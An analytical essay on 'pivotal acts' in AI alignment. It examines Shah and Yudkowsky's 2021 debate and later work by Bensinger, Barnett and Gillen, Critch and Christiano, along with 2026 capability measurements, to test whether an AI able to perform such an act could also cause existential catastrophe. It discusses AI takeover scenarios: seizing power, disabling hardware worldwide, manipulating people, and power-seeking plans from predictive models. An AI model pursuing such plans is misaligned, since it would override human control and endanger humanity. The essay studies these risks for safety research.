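# Pivotal acts: what an AI would need to perform one, and whether planning backward from a goal is a sound model

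## What the argument says and where it comes from

A pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference to the very long-run future, usually by ending the danger that some AI project will destroy the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the phrase in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. People who use it mostly imagine a powerful AI performing the act, for instance by designing molecular-scale machinery or finding a way to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

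One argument about pivotal acts is that any AI able to perform one must have general abilities, know a good deal about the real world, and plan by working both backward from its goal and forward from what it knows or has. According to the argument, such an AI could also cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, at least if nothing of similar power stood in its way. Whether it would do so is a separate question. The clearest statement of the argument comes from a researcher who accepted each step but doubted the pessimistic conclusion others drew.

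### A term with a guard on it

Yudkowsky wrote the term up in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference site whose article LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI, now hosts. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the phrase for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check that directly, so the examples do most of the work. Among the candidates are:

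- raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are far beyond the smartest unenhanced ones;
- copying human minds into computers and running them at something like an AI's speed;
- preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, if only for a time;
- nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the other three.

Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count as pivotal acts. According to the article, the first two, however welcome, would not resolve the alignment problem. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

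Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch and should not. The temptation arises when people find that their favourite project matters less than they had hoped, and look for a chain of events that might still make it relevant. For example, a researcher who wants an AI safety grant to write about self-driving lorries and unemployment can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Each step may be true, but the paper would be one small influence among very many, and the outcome would be about the same without it.

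Another example in the article is an AI that uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. This does not save the world either, since the researchers still have to solve the alignment problem and may fail. It still counts as pivotal because the uploads would be the only ones in existence and would get through a century of unhurried work in under four days. Yudkowsky also offers an analogy in which someone deals cards from a deck until an ace appears. Red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, and black aces are ones that turn out badly. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that changes it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

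Until late 2021 the article used "pivotal" for any event that decided the world's fate, so its list included both a hostile AI taking over the universe and the uploading of researchers. On 16 November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricted the term to good events and moved the bad ones under "existential catastrophe". Under the old usage, the question "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" had two very different answers, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it.

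Under the narrower meaning, the argument makes a substantive claim when it infers that an AI able to save the world could also ruin it, and that claim needs support. Under the old meaning, an AI could count as "capable of something pivotal" only because it was able to cause a catastrophe, so saying that it could cause one would add nothing.

The later post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that people were using the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for turning the extra years into lasting safety. Another would drop the term, arguing that it divides a continuous range of actions into heroic ones and the rest, whereas engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence. A defender of the term answered that advanced AI is a new kind of event, and that no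 smooth process leads from the present to a good future without some deliberate major action. This dispute is about whether the world needs a pivotal act. The argument this report examines is about what an AI would be like if it could perform one, so it could be sound even if layered defences were the better policy.

### Catastrophes, poles and chains

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition includes the second case because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some outcomes that leave people alive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, would be about as bad as extinction.

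In a unipolar world, one AI, or one group controlling it, has no rival that can check it. In a multipolar world, several AIs or groups have comparable power. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* describes this as a case where no single AI or agent takes over. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper comparing the two, suggests that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer.

Backward chaining, or backchaining, is planning that starts from the goal and repeatedly asks what would have to be true just before it. For example, someone who has to be in another city by nine might choose a train that arrives at half past eight, then work out when to set the alarm. Forward chaining starts from present facts and resources and asks what they make possible, like a cook who checks the cupboard before deciding what to make for dinner. Both methods are precisely defined in computer science, but the terms have roughly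 these everyday meanings in the November 2021 conversation.

### The conversation of 13 and 14 November 2021

In the autumn of 2021, MIRI's researchers held a series of long text-chat debates with people from other groups. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky's opening position was that every pivotal act that looked workable to him needed a powerful non-human process that searches through possible courses of events and outputs the ones that score well. He called this kind of search "consequentialism", which is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name.

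*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), the last debate in the series, came out at the end of February 2022. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, is closer to Yudkowsky in it than one might expect. A week before the exchange relevant here, Shah had written that he strongly agreed that high-impact plans require this kind of reasoning, and that people would end up building AI systems that do it. He thought such reasoning frightening only to the extent that it served a bad goal.

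On 13 November, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a training scheme called debate, in which two copies of one neural network answer a question and argue about it, and a human judge rewards the better answer. Shah imagined starting with mathematical theorems and working up to questions about the next step in carrying out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky did not believe that a system trained only on text would get that far. He argued that humans learned engineering by starting with easier things, such as chipping flint and playing with toy bricks, and that a network that learns only from writing may have no such intermediate steps. Shah expected it to get there eventually, though too slowly to compete with other kinds of AI. He then asked Yudkowsky to suppose that the text predictor did succeed, and to say what would go wrong next.

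Yudkowsky answered by asking what such a network would have to contain. A network that predicts text about multiplication must have learned something that multiplies. Likewise, one that predicts what scientists will write about new problems must contain something that does science. People do science by considering hypotheses, finding where they fail, and adjusting them until the errors go away. Someone studying the orbits of planets before calculus existed may have to invent calculus to do it. He asked whether the network contains "a little goal-oriented mind" that works in the same way, chaining backward from the aim of predicting something and forward from alternative hypotheses, or something else that gets the same results without any goals inside it.

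Yudkowsky argued that humans do it the first way and that nobody who believed in the second had described how it would work. This doesn't prove that the second is impossible. It is a fair challenge to an opponent but weaker evidence about neural networks. People in 2021 may have failed to imagine a mechanism only because they knew so little about the inside of these systems, and Yudkowsky himself was scathing about how little they knew.

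Shah checked his understanding by describing a researcher who is trying to make sense of neural networks and wants a theory that fits the existing observations and makes new predictions. The researcher chains backward from that goal by looking for hypotheses that would explain double descent, the finding that a model's errors on new data can fall, then rise, then fall again as the model gets bigger. The researcher also chains forward by looking into measurements of bias and variance, two components of those errors, to see where they lead. Shah said he thought a text predictor that amounted to a general AI would do something similar. Yudkowsky accepted the description, though he would have preferred an example from a science that people understand better. The example illustrates what the two meant by chaining and does not describe how any actual researcher or network had worked.

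They then spent some time confused over the word "prediction", which had two meanings in the discussion. Training scores the network on how well it predicts text, while a scientist tries to predict some piece of the world, such as the path of a planet. Yudkowsky claimed that training for better text prediction would produce an inner process that tries to predict the world. His question about chaining concerned that inner process.

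Shah also asked why human scientists, if they pursue goals in this dangerous way, don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky replied that individual people are too close in intelligence to have that option, and that groups with better engineering did take over large parts of the world from groups with worse. This reply does not refute Shah's main point, which is that people try to predict things as a step towards other things they want, so finding the goal of prediction inside a mind does not reveal the mind's ultimate goal.

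### What Shah granted

Shah explained his position in a message early on 14 November. The argument's premises are taken from that message, slightly rearranged. Each is a claim about any AI people build that can perform a pivotal act.

1. **It has strong abilities that generalise.** What it can do carries over from the tasks it trained on to tasks unlike them. Shah agrees.
2. **It has real-world knowledge.** Shah agrees.
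3. **It plans by chaining in both directions**, backward from a target and forward from what it currently knows or has. Shah is "happy to assume" this for the purposes of the discussion.
4. **It could use these capabilities to cause an existential catastrophe, at least in a unipolar world.** Shah agrees, with that restriction. He calls the multipolar case more complicated and leaves it aside.

Shah did not quite concede premise 3 as worded, though his remarks of the day before suggest that he found it likely. He certainly believed that high-impact plans need reasoning about consequences. That belief does not commit him to the premise, because an AI could compare the likely outcomes of its actions without building its plans by chaining both forward and backward.

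He added that none of his arguments relied on making an AI *unable* to cause a catastrophe. "The main question according to me", he wrote, is why those capabilities would serve a misaligned goal, one that differs from what the developers or humanity would want. He said that when he asked this, he kept hearing that an AI with these capabilities and a misaligned goal would plan to kill the humans in its way. That answer assumes the misaligned goal he was asking about. He listed several arguments for expecting misaligned goals but declined to say that he agreed with them. Yudkowsky gave an answer on goals in February 2022, and whether it is correct does not depend on the four premises.

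Shah's agreement is rather weak evidence that the premises are true. It shows where two informed people began to disagree, and premises that both sides of a debate accept tend to get the least examination. Others in the same series agreed less readily. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in September, objected in an email that humans are general intelligences too and that he did not think every general AI would be capable of destroying the world. Premise 4 therefore cannot rest on generality alone and needs some claim about how much ability a pivotal act takes.

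### The order in which to test the premises

A careful reader would specify which pivotal act is meant before evaluating premise 1. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky complains that optimists describe helpful AI too vaguely. They picture it providing recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Pessimists can make a similar mistake if they work out what abilities the most demanding act requires and then assume that every pivotal act requires them. Arbital's list of pivotal acts ranges from enhancing human intelligence to stopping all hostile superintelligences, and there is no reason to assume that they all take the same skills.

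Once a particular act has been chosen, the next step is to check premise 1, because a failure there is the easiest to find. If a narrow AI, one competent only in a limited range of tasks, could do the decisive part while people did the rest, the argument does not hold for that act. The next step is to check premise 2 by asking which facts the AI needs and whether it could do the job without knowing much about people, computers or its own situation.

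Premise 3 should be considered after these two, because how an AI would plan depends on what it has to plan and what it knows. Rejecting premise 3 would also weaken the argument least. An AI that reached equally good plans some other way might be just as dangerous, so a judge who rejects premise 3 still has to consider premise 4. That means comparing what the chosen act requires with what a catastrophe requires, first with no rivals and then with several. Shah's question about goals should come after that, because an AI that could not cause a catastrophe would not cause one whatever its goals were.

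## Choosing an act and working out what abilities it takes

The abilities an AI needs to perform a pivotal act depend on the act, and many proposed acts are too vague to work those abilities out. An engineer can't tell from "solve alignment," for example, what the AI would do on its first day. A usable description needs a success condition that specifies who the act stops, what it stops them from doing, and for how long.

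The deadline also matters, because it limits how much of the work people can do themselves. In a September 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that for three months to two years, only a few groups would have the most dangerous kind of AI. If he is right, research that would take people ten years is useless unless an AI does nearly all of it very quickly. Someone who expects that period to last longer, or expects governments to slow everyone down, could rely on a slower and less capable system.

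### Four candidates

Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky's view of intelligence did not rule this out, and he said he would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-checked proof could save the world. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers and their prime factors. In reality, a proof can't stop anyone from doing anything unless people use it. If they use it to write software that intruders cannot break into, for example, the act also includes writing the software and persuading others to install it, which take further abilities.

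Shah had in mind the more practical job of building tools that show people what a neural network is computing and perhaps what it is aiming at. The tools would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model if the developer ran them, believed the result and acted on it. They would keep working until someone built a model they could not read. To be pivotal, they would have to be used by every leading project, by choice or because a government required it. The AI would write the software and run a great many experiments on other networks, and it could easily repeat most of those experiments if they went wrong.

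Ngo suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this a bad choice, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than molecular engineering. Even if the research succeeds and produces a paper explaining how to build a powerful AI that does what people want, a careless group can ignore it. The paper protects the world only if the method is cheap enough that everyone adopts it, or if its discoverers use their aligned AI to do something else, which would then be the pivotal act.

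Disabling AI hardware worldwide has the clearest condition of the four. It stops everyone from training or running large models until they replace the machines. Yudkowsky uses it as a stand-in and does not advocate it. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, he says it mildly overestimates the power a real act would take. He told Ngo he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but did not name it because he thought it equally far outside what politics would currently allow. That makes his estimate of the required power hard to check. An AI disabling the hardware would have to work in the open physical world against people trying to stop it, and could not count on a second attempt.

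These four acts take very different abilities. Yudkowsky often draws conclusions from the hardware example, and these may not hold for an AI that runs experiments in a data centre.

### Whether a weak act could be enough

These differences matter less than they seem to if Yudkowsky is right that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal, as he argues in the essay for MIRI. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He expects that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. Those groups will not want to be stopped, and they will be about as capable as the people who want to stop them. Since people can't do this unaided today, the AI has to do something its makers were not close to working out themselves, and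 he thinks no system that can do this is safe merely because it is weak.

This argument overlooks that people often fail to do things they understand how to do because they lack time, money or agreement. In Arbital's example of fifty uploaded researchers, the uploads think no better than the people they were copied from, and they count as pivotal only because they run 10,000 times faster. An AI that did ordinary laboratory work at enormous speed might likewise achieve something people could not, without having any ideas beyond theirs. Its speed and numbers could still make it dangerous, but its success would not show that a pivotal act needs superhuman insight.

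Yudkowsky also points out that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and have not found one. This is some evidence that none exists, but not much, because the search has been small and has mostly covered things one group could do alone.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, rejects the idea that any single act is needed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise have exploited. None of these has to be pivotal by itself, and Shah likewise expects many modest contributions to add up.

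Whether they do depends on how the danger is spread. Five measures that each halve the risk from every project leave about 3% of it. But if any one of ten projects could destroy the world, and a measure stops each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all ten is only 35%. Christiano's picture works best for measures that protect everybody, such as better computer security or a public that takes the danger seriously, while Yudkowsky's works best if one careless group that ignores such measures can still end the world by itself. Neither has shown which case is real, and it probably depends on how far ahead the careful groups are.

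Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts that the world may need a decisive change but objects to one actor bringing it about. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he proposes a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions produce the same result over time. He had argued earlier that a company which plans to shut down its competitors by force gives them a reason to race and to distrust it. In a pivotal process, an AI might supply evidence that a model is dangerous, a government might pass a law, and inspectors might enforce it, so no single system would need all the abilities the task takes. Institutions are slow, and they might not finish within Yudkowsky's two years. If Critch is right, though, the argument about pivotal acts could be correct about the machine it describes, and still nobody would need to build one.

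Even a successful act may cause a shorter delay than its supporters hope. Yudkowsky himself says that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Disabling hardware would also only postpone it, because the knowledge of how to make chips would survive and researchers could go on improving their algorithms on paper. Governments that had lost their machines might well rebuild them quickly and in secret. An act that has to hold everyone back for thirty years therefore requires thirty years of monitoring, and an AI that did the monitoring would need many more abilities.

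### From hard tasks to general abilities

Suppose the chosen act needs an AI to do science or engineering that nobody has done before. The case for premise 1 is that such work takes abilities that carry over to other tasks.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this in terms of deep and shallow problem-solving patterns. A shallow pattern is a regularity memorised from many similar examples. A deep one is a method that works on many kinds of problems, such as searching through possible actions for one whose predicted result scores well. They agreed that a rough test is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training examples and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky thought that mathematics, alignment research and taking over the world all draw on the same deep patterns. As evidence, he pointed out that human brains have a region for vision but none for designing cars, yet people design cars anyway.

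In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tries to specify exactly how much generality the argument needs. He defines "STEM-level" AI as having the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do, though it need not already know every science. He thinks promising pivotal acts require new work in science and engineering, and that a mind can do such work only by focusing on the tiny fraction of questions that bear on the problem. He argues that if a system is this strategic about its own thoughts, it will be hard to keep it from being strategic about the outside world too.

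This last step is the most doubtful one. Choosing which lemma to try next and choosing which official to bribe both serve a goal, but they require different knowledge, and training may reward one without involving the other. Bensinger's evidence is that evolution selected our ancestors' brains for finding food and allies, and the ability to do astrophysics emerged as a by-product. This is a single case, and it shows ability at worldly tasks carrying over to science, whereas the argument needs the reverse.

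The most careful version comes from Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They begin with what they call hard tasks, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. A hard task in their sense has four properties:

- very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed;
- people can describe the result they want but not the steps to it, as when someone asks for a cake without supplying a recipe;
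- it requires things the AI did not learn in training;
- it calls on a wide range of skills.

They then argue, roughly, that nobody can foresee all the obstacles in such a project, so neither the developers nor the training process can store an answer to each one. Working out every answer in advance would also take far more computation than working out the few that turn out to be needed. The AI must therefore find its way round obstacles as it meets them, which requires recognising which actions lead to the desired result. They conclude that its behaviour will look approximately like choosing actions for the sake of an outcome, which is the consequentialist planning that Yudkowsky described to Shah.

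Barnett and Gillen give this a mathematical definition. Let *a* be the AI's early actions, *s* the state of the world some time later, and *g* whether the AI has met its goal. The goal is consequentialist if I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. This means that once you know how the world turned out, learning what the AI did early on barely helps you judge whether it met the goal. "Cure this patient" roughly fits this definition. "Never tell a lie" doesn't, because you need to know what the AI said along the way, and the final state adds little. They accept that a powerful AI will probably have goals of both kinds, like a chess player who wants checkmate and also has to keep to the legal moves.

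Their conclusions are fairly modest. The AI need not plan perfectly, and may be like a walking robot that recovers from a poke but not a hard shove. They don't say it would pursue its outcome by any means necessary, and they grant that an AI could do simple, economically useful jobs without any of this.

They say that an AI which has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another from "roughly the same reference class". That seems right, but it limits their conclusion more than they acknowledge, because the argument depends on which obstacles belong in that class. Building a rocket may involve faulty experiments and difficult suppliers, but it doesn't involve a police force hunting for the AI, so success with rockets is at best indirect evidence about how the AI would cope with the police.

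The other limit is how fast the AI has to work. Barnett and Gillen assume that useful alignment research means speeding people up thirtyfold, and note that at this rate the AI does about 97% of the work. Even if the AI's share took no time, people could do only a thirtieth of the original work themselves. If a threefold speed-up were enough, they could do a third, and might choose the parts that need the most judgement. A decade's research would then take a little over three years, which is too slow for Yudkowsky's window but fast enough if an international agreement has slowed everyone down.

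### Narrower designs and the replies to them

Ngo hoped that people could build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined, or less able, to act in it. He noted that evolution selected humans very strongly for pursuing goals and hardly at all for doing science. So it should be possible to build a system that is better than us at science but worse at nearly everything conquest requires.

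One such design is an AI that works well for hours or days and then loses track of what it is doing, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI in this way would be a sensible precaution. But he pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of around 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned out to handle about 4,000. A limit that exists only because training never went past it may not hold. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to remove it, and the measurements of task length below suggest that they had made substantial progress by late 2026.

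Ngo also proposed an AI scientist that studies data it had no part in collecting, such as the records of a particle collider. Yudkowsky thought this would be riskier than an AI that does pure mathematics but perhaps less risky than one that designs its own experiments, because choosing an experiment means searching for actions with particular consequences. He added that he knew of no pivotal act that uses only the ability to study data collected by others.

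The third design is a purely predictive model, which answers questions or writes out plans but takes no action itself. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that the LessWrong writer Raemon based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, contains the best-known reply. According to Wentworth, if all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that are bad for people, because specifying what people value takes a great deal of extra information. The plans would therefore be dangerous even if the model that produced them had no goals of its own. Raemon suggests reading the plans and discarding the harmful ones, but readers may not recognise a harmful plan, and they may have to discard an enormous number before they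 reach a good one.

This reply assumes that the model draws from all the plans that would work. Language models learn from what people have written, and people's plans for curing cancer mostly involve grant applications and clinical trials. The model's plans therefore start out close to human ones, but may diverge as developers train it to find plans that succeed.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, raised an objection in the comments that is harder to answer. He argued that the world is too large and chaotic for a complete plan. A written plan for a programme of experiments would need a branch for every possible result of each experiment and each follow-up, and would grow too long to store. Any plan of reasonable length must therefore include an instruction to look at what happened and think again, so somebody or something has to do the thinking. Commenters then discussed whether a perfect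 instruction book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his time. The commenter who had been most hopeful ended up convinced that a list of forcing lines would not be enough.

Soares's point leaves open who does the thinking. If people read the result of each step and ask for the next one, the model can stay a predictor, but the work can go no faster than they do. Bensinger warns that people who merely pass messages back and forth may not understand what they are helping with. This arrangement is therefore only as safe as their understanding of each step, and the thirtyfold speed-up would leave them very little time to gain it.

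In all three exchanges, Yudkowsky or his allies concede that a weaker system might exist but deny that it could do enough. So the narrow designs do not refute premise 1 until someone names a pivotal act that one of them could perform. Soares wrote that he had not yet found a pivotal act that needs only shallow, reactive thinking, and he encouraged people to keep looking for very specific ones.

### Where on the ladder the argument starts to hold

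The first long comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is by Ngo. He takes Raemon's argument and replaces "cure cancer" with one task after another:

- A: beat a chess grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
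- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

The argument is worded the same way for every task. It plainly fails for chess, where programs beat everyone and have never tried to acquire anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to grant it for the galaxy. He wanted to know which feature of a task makes the argument start to hold, and he found no answer in the dialogue.

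One answer was that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and entangled with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, while founding a company also involves customers, rivals and the law. Ngo replied that this did not specify how difficult or how entangled a task must be, and asked why the danger should not begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knew the threshold, but said that building a real product in an established industry full of competitors must lie above it. The commenter thought that a program that can outwit competitors is not far from noticing that it could outwit people in general.

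I think any account of the abilities an act requires should consider opponents, though other factors matter too. A task with opponents requires a model of what other minds know and will do next, and that model is useful against anybody.

Unlike a chess program, which has an opponent but only has to model the board, an AI in a competitive industry has to model people. On this reading, the argument has some force at D, is fairly strong at F and G, and is unclear at E and H, where most of the obstacles come from nature and people can handle much of the contact with the outside world. Ngo's letters are not a scale of difficulty either. He said it was an open question whether solving alignment is harder than killing everyone.

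AI has since reached rung C. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

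This bears out Ngo's guess about C in one respect. An AI helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics without taking over anything, so anyone who had put the threshold for catastrophe below that level of mathematical difficulty was wrong.

The proof does not show that a narrow system is enough. The first system to reach C was Claude, a general-purpose AI that also writes software and discusses history, rather than the specialised theorem-prover that Ngo and Yudkowsky had imagined in 2021. Perhaps the generality was necessary, or perhaps companies build general systems because they sell better and then use them for mathematics; the proof doesn't show which. It is also weak evidence about D to I. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A computer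 could check with certainty that the proof was right, which no computer can do for a company or a cancer drug.

The replies to Ngo also contain a mistake that both sides make, which is to judge whether a task is safe by imagining the wrong AI. Ngo asked about the first AI able to do each task, but one commenter answered that even chess is unsafe with an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, which might drug the grandmaster. Optimists make the opposite mistake, as Yudkowsky complained to Shah. When they argue that "an AI that helps with alignment research" would save the world, they imagine it doing thirty years of research in one, but when they argue that it is safe, they imagine it tidying up code. Both sides could avoid this by writing down what the AI does, how fast, with which tools and with how much human checking, and then using that same description to judge both what the AI could achieve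 and whether it is safe.

### How reliable the AI would have to be

An AI might have every ability an act requires and still fail, because a long project has many chances to go wrong. If an act has fifty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the whole act, the chance of completing it is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%.

If the AI notices each failure and retries the step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts do. This happens 0.25% of the time, so the chance of completing all fifty steps rises to 88%. The chance is much lower if the AI notices only half of its failures.

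| Fifty steps, each with a 95% chance of success | Chance that all fifty succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 7.7% |
| One retry, half of all failures noticed | 26% |
| One retry, every failure noticed | 88% |

Noticing errors matters about as much as avoiding them. The assumption that repeated attempts at a step fail independently also matters. If a step failed because the AI believes something false about the world, the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

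OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own AI agents finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. The rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

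These numbers allow a rough check on the calculation. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent failures, agents would have finished about 21% of the longer tasks in October and 5% in March, but they did considerably better in both months. They may be recovering from some of their mistakes, or researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable. Either way, multiplying the success rates of short tasks together underestimates the success rate on long ones.

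The other main measurement is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI completes with 50% probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

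A working week is more than ten times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents succeeded at about half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap at 80% success, where estimates based on METR's method are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated those estimates from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios may be inaccurate. But we would expect a large gap if self-contained test problems are easier for AI than equally long work inside a company.

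A time horizon also shouldn't be read as a number of steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

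Results on judgement may be more informative about an AI's ability to perform a pivotal act. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failures in this kind of work are not obvious, so an AI gains little from being able to try again.

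The four candidate acts differ greatly in how far they allow retries and checks. In developing tools for reading neural networks, many failures show up in an experiment, and an agent that succeeds 46% of the time will succeed at least once in four independent attempts about 91% of the time. People can check the results before anyone relies on them. Disabling hardware worldwide allows no comparable retries or checks. To have a 90% chance of completing fifty steps without retries, the AI would need to succeed at each one 99.8% of the time, in situations it could never have practised. Yudkowsky likewise says that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at such an act. Premise 1 therefore looks very likely to be true for acts of this sort, but it remains unproven for acts that people can break into checkable pieces.

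## What the AI must know about the world and how it could learn it

Premise 2 is easy to accept for today's leading AI models, which have read a large share of what people have put online. But someone who knows all about medieval France and nothing about computers also has real-world knowledge. To judge whether an AI could perform a particular act, we need to know which facts the act requires. They may be of four kinds:

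- published facts, such as how a type of chip works;
- how people and institutions will react to what the AI does;
- local facts, such as which machine in a factory is out of order today, and tacit ones, such as how hard a technician shakes a tube;
- facts that nobody knows yet.

To build tools for reading neural networks, an AI needs published facts about networks and has to discover new ones, which it can do by running experiments on a computer. People can handle persuading other companies to use the tools. To disable AI hardware worldwide, the AI would need all four kinds of knowledge, including where the machines are and what governments would do once the machines began to fail. An AI could therefore know enough to build the tools without knowing nearly enough to disable the hardware. If an AI knows less about people, there is also less reason to think it could cause a catastrophe.

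### Getting the knowledge and checking for it

An AI gets published facts from its training text or by looking them up. It may answer a direct question about a fact correctly and still fail to use the fact when it matters, so a better test than direct questions is a task that goes wrong unless the AI applies the fact without a reminder. For example, a judge could ask for a delivery schedule for Japan in early May and check whether it allows for the national holidays.

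Much of what an AI could know about people's reactions comes from the same text. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios from November 2021, an AI that has learned to plan by playing video games also reads hundreds of terabytes of web pages. It learns more from what the pages reveal about their writers than from their subjects. It then starts making plans that involve influencing people, much as it once made plans involving the enemies in Super Mario Brothers. Shah thought something like this would happen eventually, though perhaps not as quickly as Yudkowsky believed.

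A judge can check this kind of knowledge by asking the AI for the probabilities of future decisions, such as whether a court will block a merger, and scoring the forecasts afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A good score on mergers is only weak evidence that the AI could predict how governments would react to a pivotal act, because nothing like one has happened before.

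Nobody has written down most local and tacit facts, so an AI has to look through a camera, use a robot or ask someone who knows. Questions can still test some of this knowledge. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models on biology, found that one unreleased model outscored every other model it had tested on practical questions about virology. On two further tests, the only models that scored higher did so on the questions they answered, having refused between 35% and 90% of them. A judge who took refusals for ignorance would have underestimated those models. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could do the work in a laboratory. To test that, the judge could give it unfamiliar equipment with a hidden fault and see whether it finds the fault.

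An AI can discover new facts by reasoning, by experiment or by both. To test this, the judge can ask for a prediction that most experts would reject, record it, and then run the experiment. In mathematics, a computer can check the AI's proof instead.

### Whether text was enough

Shah expected that an AI trained on human writing, and then on people's ratings of its answers, would eventually be able to make discoveries. Yudkowsky doubted it because he saw no series of small improvements through which such a system would learn the deep patterns behind scientific work.

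He imagined a future in which people tinkered with successors of GPT-4 but never got them to design anything interesting by reasoning in writing. In that future, a different AI, which he called Living Zero, kept learning from games and practical tasks throughout its life and got steadily better at designing complicated things. He conceded that a text-trained network the size of a galaxy might find the patterns, though he thought even that was uncertain.

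Shah said he would be surprised if it took that much. He thought researchers could probably find a fairly simple method that used only text, such as training the AI to imitate a person who is reasoning well. He also expected them to find a way for a network to use more computation on harder questions. As far as he knew, attempts at this had not worked very well until then.

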